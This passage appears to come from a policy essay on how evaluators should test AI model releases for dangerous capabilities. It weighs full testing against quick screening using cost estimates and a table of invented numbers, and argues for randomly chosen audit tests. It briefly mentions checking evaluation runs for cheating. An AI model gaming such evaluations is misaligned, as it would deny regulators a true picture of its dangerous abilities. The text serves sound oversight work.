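An evaluator could fully test every release, or screen each one quickly and fully test only those that show a worrying change. Fully testing every release is more likely to find an ability that nobody thought to screen for. The main drawback is the time it takes, which is at least four weeks for most evaluations by the Code's standard.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. METR's evaluation takes about 1,000 runs. *AI #172* reports that the average cost per task on *Agents' Last Exam*, another set of agent tasks, was about $15.70 for Claude Fable 5 and $3.80 for GPT-5.5. At those prices, 1,000 runs would cost $15,700 and $3,800 respectively, though long cyberattacks cost much more per run. METR says its runs should in theory take about a day, but setting up the model, repairing broken tasks, restarting runs and checking for cheating extend the work to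 at least one or two weeks. Even a fairly automated evaluation is therefore too slow to be a quick screen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes ten releases a year and on average one brings a dangerous jump in capability. A full test takes four weeks of a team's time and finds every jump, while a screen takes one week.

| Approach | Team time per year | Dangerous jumps missed |
|---|---:|---:|
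| Full test of every release | 40 weeks | None |
| Screen that detects 80% of jumps and wrongly flags 20% of other releases | about 20 weeks | One every 5 years |
| Screen that detects 95% of jumps and wrongly flags 50% of other releases | about 32 weeks | One every 20 years |

The more cautious screen saves only eight weeks a year compared with testing everything. Whether either screen is good enough depends on how much harm a missed jump could cause. For a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, one miss every five years may be far too many.

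Screening makes sense for minor updates if the screen covers each dangerous ability separately, uses tasks that the previous model often fails, and leads to a full test whenever the result is unclear. A new base model, a much larger inference budget, or training related to a threat model should require a full test without screening first. The Code's six-month limit is a reasonable backstop for the most capable models, but the exemption for similarly safe models weakens it. A regulator could fix this by requiring a full test after a fixed number of exempted releases.

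The evaluator also needs to know how often the screen misses a dangerous jump in capability, and can find out only by fully testing some of the releases that passed it. A regulator should choose these releases at random so that the company can't predict which ones will be tested. If ten such tests found no dangerous jump, the 95% upper bound on the share of cleared releases that have one would still be 26%. A single company would take years to improve much on that, so regulators should pool results from all the developers they supervise.
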